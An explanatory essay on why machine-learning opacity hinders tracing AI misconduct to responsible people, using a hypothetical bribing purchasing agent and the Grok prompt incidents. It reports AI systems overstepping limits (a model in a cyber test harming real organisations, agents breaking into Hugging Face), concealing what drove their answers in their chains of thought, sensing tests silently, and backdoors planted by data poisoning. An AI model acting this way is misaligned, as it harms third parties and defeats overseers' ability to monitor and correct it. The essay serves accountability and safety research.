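# How the opacity of machine learning hinders tracing an AI system's misconduct to the people behind it

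## What does it mean to trace an AI system's misconduct to a person?

AI systems sometimes do things that would be wrongful if a person did them, such as offering a bribe, publishing a libel or breaking into a bank account. Calling these acts "misconduct" does not imply that the system has a mind. Tracing misconduct means working back from the act to the people whose instructions, data or design choices produced it, and then deciding which of them, if any, deserves blame. This was tedious but often possible with older software, because programmers had written its behaviour as rules and somebody could find the faulty one. Developers of current AI systems instead let a training process adjust billions of numbers until the outputs fit many examples and scores. Even when people can see all of those numbers, they often cannot tell why the system did a particular thing, a problem known as opacity.

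Suppose a garden furniture firm uses an AI purchasing agent that reads quotations, writes to suppliers and places orders. A buyer at the firm asks it to get the steel tubing for the spring order for less than last year's price. Later that day, the agent offers a supplier's sales manager a private "consulting fee" of 4,000 euros in return for an eight per cent discount, and the sales manager complains. Nobody at the firm admits to telling the agent to bribe anyone.

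Many people might have caused that offer. The buyer typed the request. The head of purchasing wrote the agent's standing instructions and may not remember everything she wrote. A software company built the agent around a language model that it rents from an AI laboratory. Staff at the laboratory chose the training material and paid contractors to rate the model's answers. Strangers wrote the training material, including forum posts, novels and court reports about how contracts are won. The agent has also been reading the purchasing department's email for six months, and somebody may have been arranging favours there.

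In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) raise a similar puzzle for criminal lawyers. They start with a real art project, the Random Darknet Shopper, which received 100 dollars in bitcoin each week to spend on an online marketplace and bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Swiss police seized the program and its purchases, and later returned everything but the Ecstasy. That case was fairly simple, so Abbott and Sarch imagine a "Random Shopper" that buys necessities for college dormitories. It starts out on Amazon, then learns from its users' content that other sites are cheaper and that people understand "necessities" broadly. If it then buys Ecstasy, and its developers could not reasonably have foreseen this, are they liable? And who counts as a developer if volunteers around the world helped to program it?

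### Who shapes the system, and when

The developer is the company that designs and builds an AI system, called the "manufacturer" in older legal writing. A trainer is anyone whose data, feedback or examples shape what the system learns, whether or not they know it. The operator, called the "owner" or "deployer" in some sources, is the person or firm that puts the system into use. One person can have more than one role. The furniture firm is an operator, but if its agent learns habits from the staff's email, the staff are trainers too.

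Different people influence a model at different stages. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it turns input into output) to improve its predictions. The developer chooses the text. The people who wrote it are also trainers, though hardly any of them know it.

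The developer then trains the model further by fine-tuning it on a smaller set of chosen examples and by reinforcement learning, in which people or programs score the model's attempts and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Contractors write sample answers, raters compare replies, and engineers design the scoring. Most of these people know they are training a model, but they can still teach it things they didn't intend. For example, a scoring rule that rewards lower prices regardless of how the model got them favours bribery as much as honest bargaining. Operators sometimes also fine-tune a model on their own records, and so take part in its training.

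Once a system is deployed, its weights normally stay fixed, and people steer it through the text it receives. The developer or operator supplies a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message. The user then adds a request. Many agents also keep a memory of notes, past conversations and documents, which the software feeds back to the model in later sessions.

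When an AI system has memory, using it is harder to separate from training it. *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021), an essay from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes an agent that has lived with its owner for years. It overhears the owner complaining about a coworker and posts lies on Twitter that wreck the coworker's reputation. The coworker blames the owner, who blames the manufacturer, and each side finds experts to support its account. The essay frames the dispute as "Design or experience?" and predicts that the answer will almost always be some of both.

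The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, already defines some of these roles. A provider develops a system and markets it under its own name, and a deployer uses a system under its own authority. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, applies these definitions to actual harms and also looks for an upstream provider, who supplied the component that failed. In the bribery case, the furniture firm is the deployer and the software company is the provider. If the fault lies in the model, the laboratory is the upstream provider. The labels depend on what each party was doing in the incident, not on what kind of company it is. For example, under the study's coding rules, a laboratory that tests its own unreleased model is that model's deployer.

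Knowledge and control are spread unevenly along this chain, and nobody controls all of it. Deployers adapt the model to the setting in which the harm occurs, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that they are often smaller and less technically able than developers. Users know best what they want from the system but may not know about weaknesses discovered earlier in the chain. Responsibility can also shift to whoever is least able to refuse it. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), software providers have in some settings pushed risk management on to end users, which works badly when those users lack practical control.

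This arrangement has no separate place for trainers. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) approves of rules that follow an action from provider to deployer to overseer, but argues that responsibility should also be traced through the model to the many contributors whose judgment it carries. This seems right as an account of causes, but it needs care as a guide to blame. The contributors might include a retired salesman whose memoir has a chapter on how he landed his biggest accounts, and although he may well have helped to cause the bribe, it would be odd to fine him for it.

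### Cause and fault

When people ask who is responsible for the bribe, they tend to conflate three questions. The first is what caused the behaviour, which could be a line in the system prompt, a batch of training examples, a scoring rule or an old email. The second is who was behind that cause. Identifying that person depends mostly on records. The firm can probably find out who edited its system prompt, but nobody has a list of everyone who wrote the internet text used in training. The third is whether that person was at fault, which depends on what they intended, knew or should have foreseen.

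An investigator can answer any one of these questions without being able to answer the others. The laboratory might show that a particular batch of examples taught the model to offer payments, but not know who wrote the batch. It might find the author and conclude that he did nothing wrong. A person can also be at fault without having caused the misconduct. Suppose the head of purchasing carelessly let the agent send offers that no colleague had checked. Her carelessness made no difference if a colleague would have approved the message without reading it.

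To establish causation, the law usually starts with the but-for cause, something without which the harm would not have happened. Carro and Lagnado (2026) explain in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* that liability requires the defendant to be a but-for cause of the injury, but that a court must also choose among the many causes that meet this test. In the furniture case, nearly everyone involved meets it. The bribe would not have happened without the buyer's request, nor without the software company's decision to build the agent.

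With trainers, the test can fail in the opposite direction. If ten thousand web pages treat kickbacks as ordinary business, the agent might stop offering the fee if all of them were deleted. But it would still offer the fee if any one of them were deleted, so no single author is a but-for cause. Abbott and Sarch describe a related difficulty with systems that learn from millions or billions of data points from different sources, where it may be practically impossible to reduce the harm to what particular individuals did.

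A person can clearly cause harm and still not be to blame for it. *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (Gless, Silverman and Weigend, 2016) gives the example of someone who touches a wire with no reason to suspect that it is connected to a bomb. She causes the explosion, but the criminal law cannot punish her for it. In another example, A injures V in a traffic accident, and V dies when B sets fire to the hospital where V was taken. V would not have been there but for A, yet the law may well attribute the death to B alone, because B's free act came between the accident and the death.

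Gless and colleagues advise against a general rule that would treat the agent as B and its choice to offer a bribe as freeing everybody who acted earlier from responsibility. What looks like the machine's own choice may be the result of somebody's negligent programming, and as long as courts cannot punish the machine, the rule would leave the victim with nobody to hold to account.

An AI system can cause harm even when everyone involved behaved reasonably. Abbott and Sarch imagine two expert programmers who separately write code for a self-driving car. The two pieces interact in a way that neither programmer could reasonably have foreseen, and the car steers into people wearing striped shirts. Engineers might trace the failure to exact lines of code and name both programmers, yet neither would be criminally liable. Recklessness requires awareness of a substantial and unjustified risk, and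 negligence requires a harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen and guarded against.

Lay people also seem to distinguish cause from fault. Carro and Lagnado had British and American participants read a short story in which a user and an AI system together empty bank accounts. In one version, the user explicitly orders the hacking. Participants judged how likely the loss would have been without each party, a question close to the but-for test, and their answers did not differ measurably between the user and the AI. But on a blame scale from 0 to 100, they gave the user 87 and the AI 47.

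Hu's *Robot Criminals* (2019) is an early statement of the tracing problem for systems that people train. Hu mainly argues that criminal law could convict certain robots, but she holds that this would not absolve their manufacturers, trainers or owners of their own criminal liability. She also accepts that no human may be sufficiently at fault for what a robot did. She suggests that robot liability might help to identify culpable individuals, which would be a benefit only if they can otherwise be hard to find. *Robot Criminal Liability* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on human–robot interaction, makes the same point about identifying culpable humans. Three years before Hu, Gless and colleagues had grouped the producer, programmer and owner under the single word "operator". Hu names trainers separately, and their role is the one that machine learning adds.

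### Three origins

Where to look for the people behind an AI system's misconduct, and how much blame they are likely to bear, depends on how the misconduct began. It may come from an explicit instruction, from an innocuous instruction with effects that its author did not foresee, or from passive observation, in which the system learned from material that nobody intended to teach it.

Suppose first that the head of purchasing wrote an instruction in the system prompt telling the agent to offer sales managers a personal fee when talks stall. The search then leads to whoever wrote it, who could equally have been someone at the software company. Blame is heaviest in this case because the writer wanted the bribe. Gless and colleagues regard intentional programming as the easy case for criminal law, in which the programmer commits the crime and the robot is her tool, however intelligent it is.

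Now suppose she wrote only "do whatever it takes to beat last year's price". She is still a but-for cause, but so are the people at the laboratory whose scoring taught the model what "whatever it takes" may include, and the dispute shifts to what each of them should have foreseen. In Carro and Lagnado's experiment, participants scored the user's foresight of the outcome at 81 when the user ordered the hacking, but at 42 when the user merely asked the AI to make money and it chose hacking itself. The user's blame fell from 87 to 50. In a further experiment that included the developer, participants judged the developer highly causal too, and this reduced the causal role they gave the user but not the one they gave the AI. Participants in these experiments were told exactly what each party had contributed, whereas a real investigator has to find that out.

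A person who is less to blame for an AI system's misconduct is still partly to blame. Gless and colleagues reject the defence that the system is unpredictable, because unpredictability is the reason to take care. They compare the defence to the plea of a zoo manager who lets a tiger out and then says that tigers are wild. But they would limit criminal liability to people who neglect reasonable measures to control the risk.

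Passive observation spreads the causes over the largest number of people. The agent may have picked up the idea of the consulting fee from a thousand pages of pretraining text, or from one exchange in the department's email. The people who wrote that text resemble the woman who touches the wire, because they had no reason to think a purchasing agent would ever act on their words. If anyone is at fault, it is more likely the developer who gathered the material without screening it, or the operator who gave the agent unrestricted access to the mailbox. Their fault would be carelessness, which is much less serious than ordering a bribe.

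The origins can also combine. An agent might offer the fee only because it had seen the emails and also had orders to do whatever it takes. Both would then be but-for causes, and neither would have been enough alone. The message that reached the sales manager could be word for word the same in every case.

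## Why can nobody read the cause off the model?

An investigator can learn little from the wording of the bribe, so the natural next step is to look inside the agent for the part that produced it. This often worked with older software. Suppose the furniture firm had bought its purchasing program in 2005. A programmer would have written rules such as "if the quotation is above last year's price, send letter 14", and somebody would have typed letter 14. If that letter offered a consulting fee, an engineer could search the code for the phrase, then check the change log to see who had added it and when. But as Stanford HAI points out, agents built from such "if/then" rules were too inflexible for the complexity of the world, and developers moved on to other methods.

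A language model also runs on code that people wrote, but that code mostly multiplies and adds numbers. The same code could run an agent that offers bribes and one that refuses to. The two agents would differ in their weights, which nobody wrote.

### How training spreads a cause across the weights

Each time the model predicts a word in pretraining, the training program measures how wrong the prediction was and works out, for each weight, whether raising or lowering it would have made the error smaller. It then moves every weight slightly in the better direction:

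new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope)

The slope is how fast the error rises as that weight increases, and the learning rate is a small number that the engineers choose. If a weight is 0.7300, the slope is 2 and the learning rate is 0.0001, the new weight is 0.7298. A page from a salesman's memoir can change billions of weights slightly in this way. The next page changes most of the same weights again. In practice, the program averages the adjustments over a large batch of text, so the writing of thousands of people can affect a single step.

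Suppose that after trillions of words the weight ends up at 0.7312. Nobody can work backwards from that number to the pages that produced it, because countless different training histories could have produced the same value. The order of the pages also matters. The slope for one weight depends on the current values of the others, so the memoir's effect on the model depended on the pages that came before it.

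Each weight also contributes to many behaviours. The weights that help the agent label a bribe a "consulting fee" probably also help it check a real consultant's invoice or summarise a corruption trial, so an engineer can't simply find the bribery weights and ask who put them there.

Researchers disagree about how thoroughly models mix their behaviours together. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models, argues that individual neurons (units that each combine many weights into one signal) are much tidier than researchers had assumed. According to testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, Goodfire found that it could remove the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations and raise the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons also seemed to have a single role that people could describe. Nobody outside the leading laboratories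 knows whether this holds for their unpublished designs. Even if it does, a neuron that responds to "payment to a person instead of a firm" would show what the agent was processing when it wrote to the sales manager, but not who had taught it to make such payments.

### What disclosure can cure

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) gives three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm reached its result. First, companies hide their methods from competitors and from people who might game the system. Second, reading code is a specialist skill. Third, the scale and nature of machine learning make it hard to follow, because it finds patterns across enormous numbers of variables in ways that don't match how people reason. A spam filter, one of her examples, adds up the weights of individual words, while a human reader recognises the story that a swindler is telling.

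A court can end the secrecy by ordering the AI laboratory to give the sales manager's lawyer its weights, training data and logs. She probably won't understand them, but she can hire somebody who does. The opacity that comes from the method remains even then, because the laboratory's own engineers have all the files and expertise and still can't tell from the weights what caused the bribe. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduces its research on the subject by admitting that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

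Disclosing the weights can still help indirectly with this last kind of opacity, because it lets outsiders run their own experiments. Until the laboratory does so, they have to rely on whatever experiments its staff choose to run.

### When two sources produce one bribe

Even an engineer who could measure each source's influence would run into a problem with the but-for test. Suppose the agent has a tendency score and offers a bribe whenever the score reaches 1.0. Two sources raise the score: the salesmen's memoirs in the laboratory's training data and the old emails in the purchasing department's mailbox.

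If each source contributes 1.0, the score is 2.0. Without the memoirs, the emails still bring it to 1.0, so the agent offers the bribe anyway. The same happens without the emails. Neither source is a but-for cause, and the laboratory and the firm can each truthfully say that the bribe would have happened without its contribution. If each source contributes only 0.6, the score is 1.2, and removing either one lowers it to 0.6, so the agent bargains honestly. Both sources are now but-for causes, although each has less influence. Courts have other tests for cases in which several causes would each have been enough.

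A real investigator doesn't see these scores. At best she can remove a source and check whether the behaviour persists, which researchers call ablation. If the memoirs and the emails each contribute 1.0, removing either one alone doesn't change the behaviour. But she would see the same result if neither had anything to do with the bribe and a line in the system prompt supplied the whole 1.0. To tell these situations apart, she has to remove the memoirs and the emails together. With 20 suspected sources there are about a million combinations (2²⁰), and testing one that includes pretraining text could mean training the model again.

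The example also makes the problem look easier than it is by assuming that influences add up. The memoirs might teach the model how kickbacks work, while the emails suggest that people at this firm tolerate them. Either source might contribute almost nothing alone, but the two might contribute 1.0 together. It would then be hard to say what share of the bribe is due to the memoirs. Any method of training data attribution, which estimates how much each example contributed to a behaviour, has to adopt some convention for dividing it.

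### Asking the model

The firm could ask the agent why it offered the fee. The agent would probably give a fluent answer, but it would write that answer after the fact, based on whatever record of the conversation it still had. The chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, is better evidence because it predates the offer. However, it helps to find the cause only to the extent that it is faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as the extent to which the written steps match the reasoning the model actually used.

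In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's chain of thought reveals what caused its answer. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured the answer and a message that presented it as obtained through unauthorised access to a computer system. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the researchers took the hint to be the cause and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned using it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

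They then trained a model in six settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a high score. The model learned to follow the hint on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in five of the six settings it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. If the purchasing agent had learned to offer fees because fees brought discounts, its reasoning might mention the discounts just as rarely.

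Other researchers have looked for unfaithfulness without planting hints. For instance, they ask a model two logically contradictory questions and check whether it gives the same answer to both and invents a different argument each time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* found that models which reason at length before answering are more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026), a follow-up on openly released models, describes an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models also did better than ordinary ones, though that comparison used only one type of hint and one set of questions. *Lie to Me* also cites evidence that the reasoning text may be more faithful than the answer the user sees, a gap that *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines. An investigator who has only the agent's emails is therefore probably worse off than one who also has its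 reasoning.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, replied to the tests in 2025 that chains of thought may be highly informative even when they are unfaithful in this sense. A model can follow a hint such as "the answer is A" without writing out any reasoning, but research summarised in *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights July 25* found that reading the chain of thought remains effective when a task requires several steps of reasoning. This seems a fair objection, but it would only partly help the furniture firm. The agent might well need to write down a plan for disguising a payment across several invoices, but it could come up with the idea of offering the payment in a single step, without writing out its reasoning.

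A chain of thought can also contain a justification for something the model was going to do anyway. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) names motivated reasoning as one of the problems behind incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems. Perfectly faithful reasoning could mention the buyer's request or an old email, since both are in the text the agent received. But even that reasoning could hardly identify the contractor whose ratings made such offers more likely, because training changes the weights without giving the model a record of who changed them.

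This evidence may also be getting worse. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues' *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended that developers monitor chains of thought, but warned that the opportunity could be fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* offered some reassurance, because a model that can't control what it writes in its reasoning is less able to hide things there. By November, however, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had found that better pretraining makes models more capable of reasoning without writing anything down, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over what they do write. It concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.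 O'Keefe and Winter's *Suspicious Minds* (2026) argues that AI which people cannot monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not give up the ability to monitor AI to gain new capabilities.

### Running it again

If nobody can trust the agent's explanation, an engineer might try to reproduce the bribe and then change one thing at a time until the bribery stops. She gives the agent the same request and system prompt, but this time it asks for a discount.

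This can happen because a language model's answer usually varies from one run to the next. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. An early difference of one word can change the rest of the message, and then the rest of the negotiation. The engineer can set the software to always pick the most likely word, but then she is studying the model under a different setting from the one used when the bribe occurred. Even then, small rounding differences between computers can change the result. The agent's surroundings also change as suppliers reply and new mail arrives.

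A model may misbehave in only some runs of the same test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. If that rate is typical and the runs are independent, an engineer who repeats the test three times has roughly an even chance of seeing nothing wrong, since (34/43)³ is about 0.49. With ten repeats, the chance is still about 10 per cent.

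Nine in 43 is a high rate. If the purchasing agent offers a bribe in one negotiation out of a thousand, the engineer needs about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once. She then needs many thousands more to check whether deleting the old emails makes bribes rarer, so a few runs without a bribe prove very little.

The model may also no longer be available, because laboratories replace their models often, and a product can keep its name while the weights behind it change. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes METR's investigators as saying that they could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI had told them its own researchers couldn't either. An investigator in that position can study the record of what the model did but can't test what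 it would have done with different instructions.

When the weights do survive, the variation between runs can be useful. OpenAI researchers took a misaligned model, one that tends to behave badly, and collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers. Both answers in a pair came from the same prompt, so the prompt could not explain the difference between them. The researchers then looked for the internal features that had contributed more to the bad answers. Many of the top 100 were related to misconduct, and the words closest to them included "fraudulent", "hacker" and "immoral".

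### How far interpretability can help

This work belongs to interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Researchers initially aimed to reverse-engineer a neural network, as a programmer might recover the source code of a finished program. *The Story So Far*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that this seemed possible because the person with the computer can see every simulated neuron, the connections between them, and which ones respond to a question.

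Reading the cause off a model has turned out to be very hard. Attribution graphs, which map how a model's internal features lead to an output, work on several models but explain only a minority of prompts, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. They wrote, as quoted by Henry, that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which, like the purchasing agent's, involve large models acting as agents over long chains of thought.

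Anthropic's team made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) explained on 3 December in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved from trying to understand models' mechanisms in full towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Another reason is that a recent run of incidents has created a growing need for "forensic investigation" and "root-cause analysis". Lindsey notes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its context drove the decision.

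The team's most promising tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to study. One learns to describe in words the activations, which are the numbers passing through the model at a given moment. The other learns to reconstruct those numbers from the description alone. Both score better when the reconstruction is closer, so the description has to contain information about the activations. The tools they tested captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

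In one case, researchers traced a model's behavior back to its training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. One such prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to champagne. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with responses still in the original language. They would have needed the laboratory's records to learn who had left those responses untranslated.

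The tools can also detect things that a model doesn't write. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* reports that they found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test in more than 5 per cent of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with about 4 per cent in ordinary use. On seven of those ten, the model had written nothing about this suspicion. In another trial, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the tool to AI agents investigating a model that other researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. These agents found the root cause more often than agents with other tools, and could do so without seeing the training data. That would help an outside investigator, although she would still need access to the model's activations. Anthropic has also developed a way to train a model to report behaviours it learned in fine-tuning.

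Lindsey says that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools on its models, but that the tools are not reliable enough to be the main defence. Their descriptions sometimes include plainly false details. For example, when a text mentions a historical dynasty, the tool may name a king who doesn't appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the themes are usually right even when the specifics are wrong, and they trust a claim more when it recurs across neighbouring words. This may be good enough for an engineer who wants to know roughly what the purchasing agent was considering, but it is much less useful for deciding which email gave the agent the idea or whose name was on that email.

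## When does misconduct come from something a person told the system to do?

An explicit instruction, such as a line in the system prompt about private fees, is the easiest source of misconduct to trace. It exists as text outside the model, so nobody needs to interpret the model's activations to find it. But an agent takes in text from many places, and the firm may have to search several of them to find the instruction.

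The obvious place to start is the buyer's request, which a conversation log should record along with the time and the account it came from. If the request mentions a fee, it is probably the source of the misconduct, unless somebody else was using the account. Agents can be bad at noticing impostors. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make AI agents misbehave. One agent mistook an impostor for its owner and obeyed an order to delete its own memory files, including its records of the people it had dealt with. A log is therefore much better evidence if the agent can't erase it.

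The system prompt is harder to check, because several parties may have written it. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes a hierarchy in which the model's developer sets rules that nobody else can override, the deploying company adds its own, and users' custom settings come last. A line about fees could therefore have come from the laboratory, the software company or the head of purchasing. Each can edit their part in seconds without retraining the model, so today's prompt may differ from the one in use on the day of the bribe.

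A version history showing who made each edit and when would help. The firm would also need the complete text that the model received that day. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) explains that code known as scaffolding combines the system prompt, the user's request and material from other tools into a single input. That code can add lines that aren't in the prompt file.

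### Grok in May 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and users of the social network X can tag it to get a public reply. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in answers to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes xAI's explanation that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. xAI said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and that whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process.

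If this account is right, the case was about as easy to trace as a case can be. The instruction was in the system prompt, and xAI knew almost to the minute when it had appeared. The company probably also knew whose account had made the edit. It blamed a "rogue employee" but, according to CNN, did not identify the person. People outside xAI could trace the replies only to the company, and they couldn't tell whether the employee had acted alone. Platformer pointed out that Musk often shared similar claims, which gave people a reason to be suspicious but is not evidence about who edited the prompt.

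*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes a similar incident in February. Users discovered an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI and had thought the change would help. He said that Musk wasn't involved. xAI had now publicly attributed a change to an unnamed employee twice in three months.

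Outsiders had little to check these explanations against. Many of the May replies were deleted within hours. The best-known version of the offending instruction came from Grok, which produced a supposed system prompt for the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci containing the instruction to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide'". Platformer and Futurism's *Smoking Gun?* warned that chatbots make such things up. Futurism also noticed that Grok was citing users' posts and news reports as evidence of tampering, so it may have been repeating the public's theory.

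After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This was a real improvement, but a prompt isn't the only way to steer a model. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April in which Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, even though xAI said the prompt had not changed. Fine-tuning could have this effect, and so could directly changing the model's internal activity. Anthropic demonstrated the second method in 2024 by amplifying the features for the Golden Gate Bridge until Claude brought the bridge into almost everything. Neither method would leave an incriminating sentence in the prompt.

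### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed instructions it no longer used, which it said a code update had unexpectedly restored the night before. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's statement at length. The update was live for 16 hours. Engineers then ran ablations on the instructions and identified three "operative lines".

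One line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to reply like a human, keep things engaging and not repeat what the post had already said. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to prioritize engaging replies over its values and to go along with any hatred already in the thread.

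None of the three lines is an instruction to write antisemitic posts. The first invites offence, but the other two could appear in an ordinary customer-service chatbot's prompt. Reflecting the tone of a post is usually harmless, but it is disastrous if a neo-Nazi wrote the post. So it is hard to say whether Grok received a bad instruction or misapplied an acceptable one. A human employee given the same three lines would hardly conclude that he should praise Hitler, which suggests that the model's training was part of the cause. But anyone who tells a bot on X not to worry about giving offence should expect some offensive posts.

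Musk gave a different emphasis, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Users do bait chatbots, and Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that in 2016 they got Microsoft's Tay to praise Hitler in less than a day. But according to Engadget, some of Grok's Nazi references appeared without any such prompting, so users can't be the whole explanation.

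If xAI's account is correct, explicit instructions caused Grok's behaviour on 8 July, but nobody at the company intended it to behave that way then. Somebody at xAI had written those lines on purpose, but the company had since withdrawn them. Somebody else put them back into use, apparently without meaning to.

Another possible cause was a line xAI had added to its published prompt over the 4 July weekend, which told Grok not to "shy away" from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. The company's list of operative lines doesn't include this one. Fortune (2025) quotes a programmer, Lucas Hansen, who linked Grok's recent shift to the right to the new prompt. Neumann and colleagues show that xAI deleted the line on 9 July and added a similar one three days later.

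The software developer Willison noticed, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, that the line about offending people did not appear anywhere in the published history of Grok's prompts. Outsiders therefore could not find an instruction that xAI blamed, although they could read one that it did not blame. xAI's account could still have been true, because the company had said that the lines were obsolete and came in through other code, and it updated its public prompts by hand. But people had to rely on the company's account.

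Even honest ablations might not have shown which lines caused the posts. The old lines and the published line were apparently both in force on 8 July, and the posts may have needed both, just as the bribe might have needed both the memoirs and the emails. xAI identified the lines it held responsible but gave no figures from its tests, so outsiders couldn't tell which combinations the engineers had tried. Later accounts have also confused the two incidents. Neumann and colleagues, for instance, say the company blamed "unauthorized changes" for the July incident, but it gave that explanation for the one in May.

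Outsiders can still learn something by testing a chatbot repeatedly. The New York Times asked Grok questions as its prompts changed and found, according to The Decoder, that by 11 July xAI's updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, had less information to work with. They asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. Around the end of October 2025, the web version of Grok 4 gave ratings from 10 to 92. A week or two later, its ratings ranged from 70 to 75. The same model averaged 24.8 both times when they used the interface for programmers.

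This comparison suggests that the model's weights stayed the same and that xAI changed something in the web version, perhaps the system prompt. Musk had reposted a claim about a prompt update on 7 November, but xAI published no documentation of it. Scarso and colleagues could date the change to within about two weeks and make a good guess at where it was, but they could not determine what it was, who made it or why.

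### Instructions hidden in training data

People can also tell a model what to do by giving it examples. If a fine-tuning dataset contains fifty negotiations in which the buyer offers a private fee and gets a discount, it teaches bribery as surely as a written order would. The laboratory's staff or contractors might have written those examples, and so might the software company or the furniture firm if either had fine-tuned the model. An investigator would want the exact dataset and a record of who contributed each example and when. That could lead her to a contractor's account, although a contractor who meant to cause harm might have used a false name.

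Someone who wants to corrupt a model through its pretraining text may need to add very little. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data to make the models produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training data.

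In one respect, this makes blame easier to assign. One person could write 250 documents, so a planted behaviour may have a single author who intended it, unlike one learned from ten thousand web pages that treat kickbacks as normal. Removing all the planted documents before training should also prevent the behaviour, so as a group they are a but-for cause of it.

The planted documents are hard to find. If the other documents are about as long as the planted ones, roughly one in 620,000 is planted, and an investigator who picked documents at random would have to read about 430,000 to have an even chance of seeing one. The odds get worse as training datasets grow, because the number of planted documents needed stays about the same. She might not realise that there is anything to look for, because a model that misbehaves only when its input contains a particular phrase will pass ordinary tests.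 If she rewords the buyer's request when she reruns the negotiation, she may remove the phrase by accident.

If she does identify the phrase, she can search the training data for it and will probably find the documents quickly. She might then find each document's web address and collection date in the laboratory's records, but she would still have to find out who controlled those pages.

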